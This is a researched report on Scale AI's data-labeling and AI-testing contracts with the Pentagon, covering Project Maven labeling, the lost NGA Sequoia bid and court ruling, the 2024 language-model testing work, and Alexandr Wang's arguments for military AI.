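# Scale AI's data-labeling and AI-testing contracts with the Pentagon

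## Scale AI, the Pentagon's AI offices and Alexandr Wang's case for defense work

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that prepares training data for artificial intelligence (AI) models and tests the models. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016. Its early customers included developers of self-driving cars, who needed people to mark the objects in street images so that a model could learn to recognize them. The company then moved into satellite imagery, online retail and chatbots. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has bought labeling, testing and software from Scale.

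*Scale AI*, an investor profile by Sawhney, Maini and Burch last updated in October 2025, puts the Scale Data Engine at the center of the business. Customers use it to collect, sort and label data. The labeling is done by people, by software, or by software with people correcting its first pass. Scale also sells an evaluation service for finished models and two platforms that run on language models. One platform, Donovan, helps government staff search and summarize information.

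The Pentagon turned to data labeling to train software that could sort the imagery its analysts had no time to review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Computer vision software, which finds objects in pictures, can do the first sorting, but it learns from examples. Ordinary photos don't teach it what a truck looks like from a drone, so people first have to mark the trucks in drone footage.

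Scale labels data and tests AI models. For a phone app that finds cats and dogs in photos, data labeling means that people go through thousands of pictures, draw a box around every animal and tag it "cat" or "dog". The model is then trained on these labeled pictures. Test and evaluation comes after the model is built, when a tester runs it on photos that weren't used in training and counts the cats it missed and the other objects it marked as cats. The tester needs correct labels for these photos too, to check the model's answers, so a labeling company can move into testing fairly easily.

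### The Pentagon's buyers

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in imagery from aircraft and satellites. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) quotes Cukor as saying at the time, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." The department had given his team about 36 months to work out how to buy it.

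Google was an early partner in Maven. In March 2018 it confirmed to Vanian that it was working with the Defense Department, which was using Google's open-source TensorFlow software to recognize objects in drone video. A spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Employees had already expressed unease anonymously to the technology site Gizmodo. Employees then protested inside the company, and Google withdrew from Maven that year. Palantir, a data-analytics company, soon took its place and became the program's main industry partner.

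Around 2022 the Pentagon divided up Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the imagery work, including building computer-vision models. The central AI office took over the text-based functions and paid for Palantir's licenses. Palantir dates the NGA's takeover to 2023, when Maven became a program of record there (a program with its own line in the defense budget).

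Two things have since gone by the name Maven. The NGA's Maven makes the models that detect objects, and Scale's labeling was part of that work. Maven Smart System is Palantir's command-and-control software, which puts those detections on a map beside other intelligence and lets an officer pick a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that administration of the Smart System move from the NGA to the central AI office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) left open what would happen to the NGA's own Maven. Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of a history of the project, told the outlet that in theory nothing would change there.

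That central office has had three names. It began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). In 2022, according to the office's own history, the Pentagon merged the JAIC with the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and a data program called Advana to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Feinberg placed it under the undersecretary for research and engineering in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, with a promise in the announcement that existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a September executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence"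 instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change does not mark a technical milestone.

The sums attached to these offices' contracts are easy to misread. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, not the amount it has paid. An obligation is money it has legally committed to pay, which can be a small fraction of the ceiling or nothing. Palantir's Maven contract of May 2024, for example, had a ceiling of $480 million, which the Pentagon raised a year later to nearly $1.3 billion because it expected more demand. Scale's 2022 agreement with the JAIC, for nearly $250 million, was a blanket purchase agreement, under which agencies may place orders with approved vendors on standing terms and the vendor earns nothing until an order arrives. An other transaction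 agreement is a flexible contract outside the normal procurement rules, which the Pentagon uses for prototypes and for production after a successful prototype.

### What Wang argued

Wang ran Scale until June 2025 and was for years among the most visible advocates of military AI in the American technology industry. He makes his case at greatest length in *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay he posted on Substack, probably in late 2022, since it treats 2023 as the near future. A House Armed Services subcommittee printed the essay in the record of its 18 July 2023 hearing, where Wang testified. The House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Man and Machine* (2024).

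Wang began his case with rivalry with China. He told the subcommittee that the country that fits new technology into its forces fastest wins wars, and that China had understood this about AI while the Pentagon kept paying for aircraft carriers. In the essay, he supported the claim with public leaderboards. Chinese companies and universities held the top five places on COCO, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and four of the first five in a 2022 contest on finding objects in hazy aerial images. These results were real, but the entries were far from being fielded weapons.

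Wang then turned from rivalry to data. American forces own the world's largest fleet of military hardware, which he said generates 22 terabytes of data a day. Most of that data is wasted because crews overwrite the hard drives or put them in closets. Wang argued that commercial models would do badly on military problems because they have trained on almost no military data, and that the side that collects and labels its own would gain a lasting lead. "Data is actually the ammunition in an AI war," he said, nearly the reverse of Cukor's remark six years earlier.

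Third, Wang argued that test and evaluation should become a standard part of procurement. He praised the Pentagon's existing ethical principles for AI but said somebody had to check each system against them.

The spending comparisons are the weakest part of the case, because Wang's ratio changed from one statement to the next. In the essay he estimated that China's military had spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion on AI in 2020, out of a budget of $178 billion, while the Pentagon had spent $800 million to $1.3 billion out of $693 billion. By those estimates, China spent about twice as much in dollars and about eight times as much as a share of its military budget, and Wang rounded the second ratio up to ten. At the hearing he put the gap at "roughly three times", at first for government spending as a whole and then, under questioning, for military AI. By January 2025 he put it at about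 ten times, now for "AI implementation and adoption", and gave no source. These ratios measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they also do not show that the gap was widening.

In the essay, Wang proposed shifting 25% of the defense budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. On the 2020 budget, that would be about $173 billion a year, more than a hundred times what Wang said the Pentagon then spent on AI, although "AI-enabled capabilities" would also include a drone or missile with some AI in it. He also proposed "Grand Challenges", large programs in fields such as battle planning and automated target recognition. His recommendations to the subcommittee were more investment, a central repository for military data with a plan to label as much of it as possible, mandatory testing, new projects modeled on Maven, and AI training for the workforce.

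A full-page advertisement appeared in *The Washington Post* on 21 January 2025, the day after Wang attended President Trump's inauguration. It contained only the sentence "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" and a link to a letter on Scale AI's website. In the letter, Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. He argued that the government should follow the companies' example. He also asked for cheaper energy, a task force on the AI workforce, federal agencies with "AI-ready" data by 2027, and testing standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In an interview for *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025), Wang said, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

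Six weeks later, Wang took a different position in a paper with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that destabilizing advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers and that capable AI could help rogue actors cause a catastrophe. Its central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which a state that seeks sole dominance in AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. This is in tension with the full-page call to win. It also differs from Wang's position at the 2023 hearing, where he called artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human ability, an ill-defined concept and said that predictions of its arrival often distracted from present work.

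### Scale's interest, and the replies

Many of Wang's recommendations called for products or services that Scale sold. Labeling the military's data would require labelers, and a federal budget with 30% for data would enlarge the company's main market. Mandatory testing would require testers, and Demarest (2024) reported that the CDAO chose Scale to help it test generative AI seven months after the hearing, which raises a separate question about Scale's independence. The list of Grand Challenges included battle planning, and Wang told the subcommittee that military planners were already using Scale's Donovan in exercises. For his workforce proposal, he cited a Scale center in St. Louis with more than 300 AI jobs.

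Wang's requests only partly matched Scale's business. He asked for computing power and energy, which Scale does not sell, and under the 60/30/10 formula the largest share would go to other companies. He also did not hide Scale's interest. His opening statement to the subcommittee listed the company's government products, and the chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that the Pentagon was a customer.

At the hearing itself, Representative Richard McCormick objected that China cannot come close to matching American private investment in AI. Wang granted that the private sums were "incredible" and narrowed his claim to military uses. Another witness, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, was more hopeful than Wang about the overall contest and thought language models might be moving the advantage back to the United States. But he agreed with Wang completely on military data. Because Kitchen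 was not there for a labeling company, his agreement was the strongest support any of Wang's premises received that day.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the spring of 2026, makes a broader attack and includes Wang's advertisement and testimony among its examples. It argues that companies have used the fear of China to win contracts and looser regulation, and that the fear rests on a misreading. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state racing to build artificial general intelligence would have to do. Talk of a race also makes cooperation on safety harder. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that Washington's stated aim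 of "global dominance" undercut the people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

This answers Wang's 2025 argument better than his 2023 one, which was about drone swarms, radar jamming and image recognition. A Chinese plan for the civilian economy is poor evidence of what the Chinese military is buying. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also from 2026, partly supports Wang. It puts the American lead in frontier models at two or three months, down from a year or more, which supports his warning that China was close behind. But it also finds that models are becoming interchangeable commodities, and in such a market there may be no decisive point for anyone to reach first.

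Wang's supporters have mostly defended his motives. Albergotti acknowledged that some critics saw self-interested hype in the five-point plan, but called that reading "a huge mistake", given what the United States stood to lose by dismissing AI. In ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, the host credited Wang with working for the Pentagon and thinking seriously about national security before it was fashionable. This defense has some merit, since Wang took up the cause when most American AI companies were staying away from defense, a complaint made in the essay. But sincere motives don't establish whether the ratios were right or how much labeling the Pentagon needed to buy.

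In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Wang left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab, and Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became chief executive. Wang had continued to make his case in Washington until a few weeks before the deal. On 1 May he spoke about American leadership in AI at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). His view of which country was ahead had changed over time. In 2023 he called military data a "jump ball", and in January 2025 he told Albergotti that the US government held far more national security data than the Chinese Communist Party. In written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 April, Wang (2025) called the contest with China neck and neck, with the United States ahead on computing power, the two level on algorithms and China ahead on data. Throughout, he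 advised investing in data.

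## Labeling images for Project Maven

Scale was selling data labels to the Pentagon almost three years before Wang told Congress that data was the ammunition of an AI war. Jeans and Cai's early 2024 Forbes investigation, *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, traced Scale's first Defense Department contract to 2020 and tied it to Maven. The department wanted a new labeling vendor for the program, two years after the protests at Google, and several people familiar with the matter said it asked Scale to apply. A person familiar with the deal said the government "held their hand through the process". John Brennan, who ran Scale's public-sector business, declined to discuss Maven, citing publicity clauses. According to three sources, Maven brought in most of Scale's federal revenue as of 2023.

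Jeans and Cai described a deal of around $100 million over four years but did not give a contract number. An Army Research Laboratory contract from September 2020 fits their description well. HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, an entry in a database of government contracts, reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a $90.9 million fixed-price award for research on producing "high-quality annotated datasets". The Army received one bid, which is consistent with officials having sought out Scale. It obligated $16.5 million at the start and $105.6 million by the time the contract ended in September 2024, more than the sum first announced.

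Neither the announcement nor the database entry mentions Maven, so the match is an inference, but a later NGA contract supports it. On 29 July 2024, about six weeks before the Army contract ran out, the NGA gave Scale a one-year, $24 million "bridge" contract for Maven labeling, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. The Army contract had averaged about $26 million a year. The timing and similar yearly price suggest the NGA was continuing the same work under its own name.

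The Army Research Laboratory hired Scale again in August 2025 for AI research and development services, with a ceiling of $99.5 million over five years. Eleven companies bid. HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011* lists obligations of $2.3 million as of 11 September 2025, three weeks into the contract. Exercising every option on the orders placed by then would have brought the total to $4.5 million. The Pentagon described the contract as support for the laboratory's basic and applied research, and nothing in the HigherGov entry connects it with Maven.

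### From the first box to the final audit

Companies seldom publish how they label military imagery. Scale's methods became public because it sued over the contract that replaced its Maven work. In *Scale Ai, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the judge at the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts, quoted long passages of Scale's bid.

Before labeling begins, the customer needs an ontology, a fixed set of categories that keeps labelers from giving the same vehicle different names. Scale's new labelers practice on training tasks and move to live work once they reach a baseline accuracy of about 70%. A labeler Scale calls an "Attempter" makes the first pass over each image or video. Attempters on live work must maintain 70–75% accuracy, depending on the type of data, and meet a speed target.

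The task next goes to a Reviewer, a more experienced worker who checks the full scene and must maintain 95% accuracy. Every task passes through this review before it reaches the NGA. Scale also uses "linters", automated checks on the labels. After the review, auditors recheck a sample of the finished tasks. Scale told the NGA that it audits more heavily during critical periods. The public version of the opinion omits the share of Maven images and videos that Scale audited over a 12-month period.

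Scale judges its output by the accuracy figure from the audit. For each object, an auditor compares the labeled box with the correct one and calculates the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Scale proposed to count a label as correct if the IoU was at least 20%.

An invented example shows how loose a 20% threshold is. Suppose the correct box around a truck measures 10 by 10, and the labeler draws a box the same size but 6 units too far right. The boxes overlap in a strip 4 units wide and 10 units high, an area of 40. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 units. The IoU is 40/160, or 25%, so the label passes at a 20% threshold but fails at 50%. With boxes of equal size, a 20% threshold allows a sideways error of up to two-thirds of the box's width, while a 50% threshold allows one-third. A box that encloses the whole truck could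 have five times the truck's area and still pass at 20%.

The auditor's counts then go into the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed objects)

In the same invented example, labelers have drawn 100 boxes in a scene with 100 real objects. At the 20% threshold, 90 boxes match an object. The other 10 boxes count as false labels and 10 objects count as missed, so the F1 score is 180/200, or 0.90. At the 50% threshold, only 60 of the same 100 boxes match, and the score falls to 120/200, or 0.60.

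The more of Scale's real labels fell between 20% and 50%, the more the choice of threshold mattered, but the opinion doesn't include that number. If labelers placed nearly every box well, both thresholds would give almost the same score.

Scale promised an F1 score of 95% in its own audits and 90% in government audits. When the NGA asked about the difference, Scale said it deliberately held itself to a higher standard than the customer required. Judge Zachary Somers did not see how labels could score 95% when Scale checked them but be guaranteed to score only 90% when the government did, although he did not base his decision on this point.

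### The Sequoia competition

On 23 September 2024 the NGA opened bidding for Sequoia, its largest labeling effort to date, worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years. Spread evenly, that would be about $101 million a year, four times the price of the bridge contract. But Sequoia is also broader, since NGA (2024) listed Maven as one example of the programs it would support, along with other work across the agency and the Defense Department, including models that process text. The agency would choose a single winner.

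Price counted for much less than quality. In the first round, bidders had 45 minutes to demonstrate their methods. The NGA rated Scale "Outstanding" for quality control and for labeling commercial overhead imagery, and "Good" for the other features of its platform. It rated Scale's eventual rival, Enabled Intelligence, "Good" for labeling the imagery and "Outstanding" in the other two categories.

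Four companies went on to submit written proposals. The NGA found three of them, including Scale's, unacceptable on performance metrics, which covered bidders' accuracy standards and how they would measure them. Scale was also the only bidder to fail the security factor. Only Enabled Intelligence's bid was acceptable. The contracting officer could have ended the evaluation there, but she recommended keeping Scale in the running, and in June 2025 the NGA sent both companies a list of problems to address. Scale's revised bid passed on security but was still unacceptable on performance metrics, and under the rules one such deficiency was enough to rule out a bidder.

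The NGA awarded Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence on 25 September 2025. The news came out only in November, after a government shutdown, as Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported. Enabled Intelligence, founded in 2020 and based in Falls Church, Virginia, was much smaller than Scale. Its partners in the bid included the defense contractor BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

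Scale played down the loss. In a statement quoted in Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, it said it was proud of its four years on the program and that its public-sector business was growing regardless of any one award. It had recently signed the Army research contract and a CDAO agreement worth up to $100 million, both with ceilings far below Sequoia's. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported the CDAO agreement that September.

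### Why the NGA rejected Scale's bid

The NGA gave three reasons for the deficiency: an inconsistent quality-control process, conflicting accuracy standards and the 20% IoU threshold. Scale disputed all of them in court.

Scale's accuracy standards conflicted because it promised 90% for finished data but asked Attempters for 70–75%. Scale argued that the NGA had misread the bid and that the lower figure applied only to labelers in training. This was wrong, because Scale had told the NGA in a written answer that Attempters "on a production queue" had to maintain 70–75%.

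The NGA was more worried about how many errors the later checks would have to fix. If accuracy means the share of labels that are right, a first pass at 70% leaves 30 errors in every 100 labels. To reach 95%, reviewers and software must fix 25 of them without adding new ones. After a first pass at 90%, they would need to fix only 5 of 10. Enabled Intelligence proposed 95% accuracy on the first pass, followed by a check of every label. Somers compared Scale's plan to having C students do the work and A students correct it.

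Such a plan can work if the correctors are good enough, and Somers accepted that Scale might have produced labels as accurate as its rival's. But Scale needed to show how its Reviewers would raise accuracy from 70% to 95%. It pointed mainly to the NGA's statement that Scale's linters had increased accuracy, which Somers found did not explain how the labels would improve that much.

Scale's best evidence on quality control was the "Outstanding" rating from the first round. It argued that the NGA could not praise the process in a demonstration and then fail the bid over the same process. Scale also argued that the NGA had no right to consider quality control under performance metrics, but its lawyers withdrew that argument during the hearing after Somers questioned them about it. He answered both arguments anyway. The quality-control part of the demonstration lasted about 15 minutes, while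 the written proposal went into far more detail. He compared the demonstration to a trailer and the proposal to the full film, which critics may still dislike after enjoying the trailer.

The most technical dispute was over the IoU threshold. The NGA compared Scale's 20% threshold with the 50% or more used with xView1, a public collection of labeled satellite images, and with the higher threshold in Maven's own test and evaluation. Scale replied that a Reviewer checks every task anyway, so a lenient audit adds no risk. Somers found that this confused reviewing with auditing. Reviewers correct individual tasks before delivery, and auditors then measure whether the whole process, including the review, has worked. If the audit accepts poor labels, it can't reveal that Reviewers have let them through.

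Scale also argued that the comparison with xView1 was unfair because objects in Maven's imagery are smaller and often overlap. This argument has some merit. If a labeler places a box two pixels too far to one side, the IoU for an object 50 pixels wide is still 92%, but for one 5 pixels wide it drops to 43%. A threshold of 50% is therefore much harder to meet on small objects, even for careful labelers. But loose boxes are also riskier in crowded scenes, where, the NGA noted, a badly placed label may point to the wrong object.

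Somers did not settle that technical question. Scale had cited no evidence for its claim about small objects, and when he asked for some at the hearing, its lawyers had none. They had also failed to contest the comparison with Maven. That failure was more damaging, because Scale had based its bid on its Maven work and used that experience as a selling point. Labels are also used to grade models in testing, so it is hard to justify checking them less strictly than a model's answers.

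### The protest and the ruling

Scale first filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that reviews contract protests, on 29 December 2025. A GAO protest can automatically pause the disputed contract, but the NGA overrode the pause, citing an "urgent and compelling need" to keep labeling going and prevent "mission failure". The GAO dismissed the protest in late January. Two days later, on 30 January 2026, Scale sued in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Business Insider's *Meta-backed Scale AI is taking the Department of Defense to court* (2026). Enabled Intelligence joined the case on the government's side.

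In court, Scale also argued that Enabled Intelligence's winning price was suspiciously low, at 15% below Scale's and 33% below the government's own estimate, and that the NGA should have examined whether the company could do the work for that money. By these figures, Scale's own price was about 21% below the estimate, which weakens the argument. Enabled Intelligence charged by the label and provided its platform at no charge, regardless of how many NGA staff used it. The NGA had considered and accepted that arrangement. Somers held that the bidding rules let the agency decide whether to investigate a low price, and he cited an earlier case in which a court had upheld a price 60% below the government's estimate.

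Scale also pointed out that Enabled Intelligence had left required software license terms out of its first proposal. The NGA had asked for the missing license and received it. Somers found that the rules allowed the agency to eliminate a bidder for such an omission but did not require it to.

Scale's most promising objection was that the NGA should not have given Enabled Intelligence credit for BAE's past work, because the bid did not meet the conditions for claiming it. Somers wrote that Scale "may even be correct." But he thought that without BAE's record, Enabled Intelligence would probably have received a neutral rating at worst, which would not have removed it from the competition.

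At the hearing, the judge suggested a better argument. If the NGA had eliminated Enabled Intelligence, it would have had no acceptable bid and might have reopened discussions, giving Scale a chance to repair its own proposal. Scale had not made that argument in its written filings, so he would not consider it. He complained throughout the opinion that Scale had made too many arguments, with sixteen separately headed subarguments in its opening brief, and had developed too few of them. A more focused challenge might have done better on the issue of experience, though probably not on the accuracy standards.

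Somers ruled for the government and Enabled Intelligence on 31 July 2026, upholding the NGA's view that Scale's written plan for the next contract was too risky. The court released a redacted version of the ruling on 18 August. The law required Somers to decide whether the NGA's judgment was rational and followed the agency's own rules, without substituting his own judgment. He did not assess the quality of the labels Scale had delivered under its earlier contracts. In its bid, Scale said its existing Maven work followed a quality-control process that the government had approved.

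Enabled Intelligence, which holds the contract that covers Maven's labeling, has begun using more automation. In August 2026 it added the AI company Seekr as a subcontractor on its national security work, including NGA programs (Edwards, 2026, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*). Seekr is to build AI agents that speed up labeling and quality checks while keeping accuracy at 95%.

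## Testing AI for the Pentagon, from the 2022 agreement to the 2026 expansion

Scale AI's testing work for the Pentagon began with a blanket purchase agreement announced in January 2022, sixteen months into its Army labeling contract. Scale said the JAIC had selected it as a "government-wide AI partner" under the agreement, which had a $249 million ceiling. That figure was misleading as a measure of Scale's award because it was the combined limit for all 79 companies that had received agreements. GovCon Wire (2022) nevertheless reported that the JAIC had awarded Scale a $249 million agreement, and two years later Demarest still wrote that Scale had won a contract of nearly $250 million.

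### One ceiling for 79 companies

The JAIC set up the agreement as part of a change in its role. It had begun by building AI products, but by early 2021 it was focused on helping the rest of the department adopt them. According to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, said military users needed funding and a ready-made contract to reach companies with useful technology. A standing agreement with approved testers would supply the contract, and any federal agency could use it.

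The companies shared one spending ceiling, which was planned before any of them had won a place. Edwards (2021) reported that the JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements worth up to $249.5 million in total. Pinelis gave a rounded ceiling of $250 million for the whole deal, according to Inside Defense. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) put the total at $249,548,124. Split evenly among the 79 companies, that is about $3.2 million each. If each company had its own ceiling of $249.5 million, the total would have been up to $19.7 billion.

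Scale's announcement accurately described the sum as a ceiling, but it also called Scale "the JAIC's AI readiness partner" and left out the other 78 companies. The JAIC did not confirm the awards until 10 February (Pomerleau, 2022), so early coverage had to rely on the companies' own announcements. Several companies used the same figure. DataRobot (2022) announced its selection under a "$249 million-ceiling" agreement, as did CalypsoAI in a release published by Paladin Capital Group, *Paladin Portfolio Company CalypsoAI to Support $249 Million-Ceiling Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2022). CalypsoAI is not among the 79 holders listed in Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement*, but it took part as a partner of Noblis, which is. Octo was clearer than most and called the arrangement a "multi-award contract".

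The $15 million limit probably applies to each order rather than to each company's agreement, because the ordering guide, which sets out the rules for placing orders, applies it that way. The original solicitation did too, though it allowed for exceptions, according to HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). But in its notice, which counted 44 small businesses and 35 large ones among the winners, the JAIC described $15 million as the ceiling "for each agreement award", and Pomerleau accordingly reported that each contract was worth up to that amount. Under the guide's rules, Scale could win several orders of up to $15 million each, as long as the orders of all 79 companies stayed below the shared ceiling.

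Scale's agreement gave it only the right to compete for this work. An agency that wants to buy testing first describes the job and estimates the cost, and the CDAO checks that the job falls within the agreement's scope. A contracting officer then sends the request to every company with such an agreement. The guide recommends giving them ten days to reply, and price must be a factor in choosing the winner. Officers can skip the competition for urgent work, or when only one company can do the job.

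Scale appears to have won no orders under its agreement in the first three years. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, an entry last modified in April 2025, showed $0 obligated to Scale, with ordering open until January 2027. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* showed $0 for all holders combined as of about spring 2025, so the others seem to have won nothing either. The database is inconsistent, giving the ceiling as $249 million in Scale's entry and $15 million in the group's, and public records leave out classified orders. Still, at $15 million per order, the database would have to be missing at least 17 orders for spending to have reached the $249 million ceiling.

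### An exam for language models

In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to develop a way of testing large language models. Six months earlier the office had set up Task Force Lima to study how the military could use generative AI. The testing contract probably did not come through the 2022 agreement, which had no recorded orders. In *From Prototype to Production*, Scale's head of defense, Harris (2025), described two and a half years of prototype agreements with the CDAO up to September 2025, a period that includes the testing contract.

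Software can score an image model against labeled pictures, but text rarely has a single correct answer to compare with. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* gives the example of a model that produces five generally accurate responses whose different sentence structures could change their meanings.

Someone who understands the subject has to decide what a good answer looks like, because a program that counted matching words would misjudge some answers. For example, an officer might ask for a summary of a report on a failed convoy. "The convoy stopped after the bridge collapsed" and "The bridge collapsed after the convoy stopped" use the same words but reverse the order of events, so the program would wrongly treat them as equivalent. Two other summaries could both be right but share few words, and the program would wrongly treat them as different.

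Scale AI planned to have people from the Defense Department help create pairs of prompts and responses. Several layers of reviewers would then check that each response was as good as one expected from a person in the military. The approved pairs would form holdout datasets, which developers must not use for training because a model that had already seen the questions could repeat the answers. The datasets would cover general knowledge, truthfulness and other subjects relevant to the department. Scale AI's example of a task to test was organizing the findings of after-action reports.

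Scale would then run existing language models on the prompts and evaluate their responses. The results would go into model cards, short documents that describe what a model is suited for and how well it performs. Officials wanted to automate as much of this as possible so they could quickly get a first idea of where a new model would do well or fail. Scale also planned to collect user feedback, because a model can score well and still be of little help in practice.

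As a final step, the CDAO wanted models already in use to alert its officials when they were being used on subjects outside those Scale had tested. For example, if staff began asking a model tested on after-action reports for legal advice, its good scores would be little indication of how good that advice was.

Demarest noted that Scale's announcement did not include a dollar value. The public accounts date from the start of the contract and describe plans. They do not show whether Scale finished the datasets, which models it tested or how the models scored, so outsiders cannot judge how well the method worked.

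Even a carefully built exam is a limited guide to what to buy. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90 out of 100 prompts. Allowing for chance, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%, so a rival that got 94 right is not clearly better. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 dangerous answers a day in an office that asks 10,000 questions daily. Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the questions people will ask in practice.

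The Pentagon could find out how useful its tests are by comparing a system's scores with its performance after purchase, which requires good records. The GAO has recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and all four agreed.

### From $100 million to $500 million

In September 2025, Scale announced a five-year other transaction agreement with the CDAO for production, with a ceiling of $100 million. The agreement was worth much more to Scale than a place on a list of 79 companies. In May 2026, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $500 million, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026).

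Military organizations can buy four things under it, according to Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*:

- the Scale Data Engine, which includes labeling of camera, infrared and radar imagery, for uses such as software that helps people recognize targets
- the GenAI Platform, on which government staff adapt language models to their own data, test them and put them to use
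- Donovan, the product for searching and summarizing information, which Scale sells as an aid to decisions
- engineering "sprints", short data or software projects with a fixed result

All of them are available on the Pentagon's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

Ordering is much easier than under the 2022 agreement, where a military organization would normally have to invite bids from all 79 companies to order testing. Now it sends its money to the central contracting office and starts a project with Scale at pre-negotiated prices, without a new competition. The CDAO pays part of the cost.

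Little of this resembles the work Scale did in 2024. None of the four items is purely a testing service. The Data Engine and the GenAI Platform include testing tools, but customers use them mainly to check models they are building or adapting themselves, which differs from an outside examination of a finished model to help the Pentagon decide whether to use it. The first project, Axios reported, was a $40.7 million commitment for AI-ready data, which took up two-fifths of the original ceiling. Scale also offers testing as a specialized service. In May 2026, Scale and the reseller Carahsoft announced that service and the GenAI Platform for Carahsoft's GSA Schedule, a government price list from which federal agencies can buy, according to Intelligence Community News.

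Scale has not made clear how much the Pentagon has ordered. Harris wrote that demand had exceeded the original ceiling and that customers included parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public-sector business, was a little more cautious in Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), saying the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first agreement. Neither gave a total. If "demand" meant signed orders, projects after the first one would have had to total nearly $60 million in less than eight months. It may also have included projects that customers were still planning. Bloomberg Law reported that the Pentagon had "awarded a $500 million contract", but that figure is again a ceiling rather than an award. This time, Scale does not have to share it with 78 other companies.

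Two other awards are known, but neither has a clear link to the CDAO agreement. BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC* lists a $32.2 million Pentagon contract for agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, a planned aircraft from which American leaders could command forces during a nuclear war. The other is a November 2024 prototype agreement with the Joint Interoperability Test Command, which checks that military information systems work together. Federal Compass' *Defense Award* lists about $1 million in obligations for it but does not describe what Scale was to do.

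The CDAO's name change in November 2026 should not affect Scale's agreement, since the office promised to continue its partnerships. But the office's work has become harder to follow. Vincent found that its redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, while earlier versions had listed other officials and their positions. Pentagon spokespeople also declined to provide an updated organization chart. A company that objected to how Scale had tested its model could not find out from the website which official to contact.

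### Scale's independence as a tester

The Pentagon wants independent testers. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a one-page guide for buyers, promises "vetted vendors to perform independent T&E services". Scale has a conflict of interest because it sells AI products to the same office it designs tests for. One of those products, Donovan, runs on language models, so Scale stood to gain if the tests favored the kinds of questions Donovan handled well. Scale also planned to build the tests into its own testing platform, which could make it harder for the CDAO to switch testers later.

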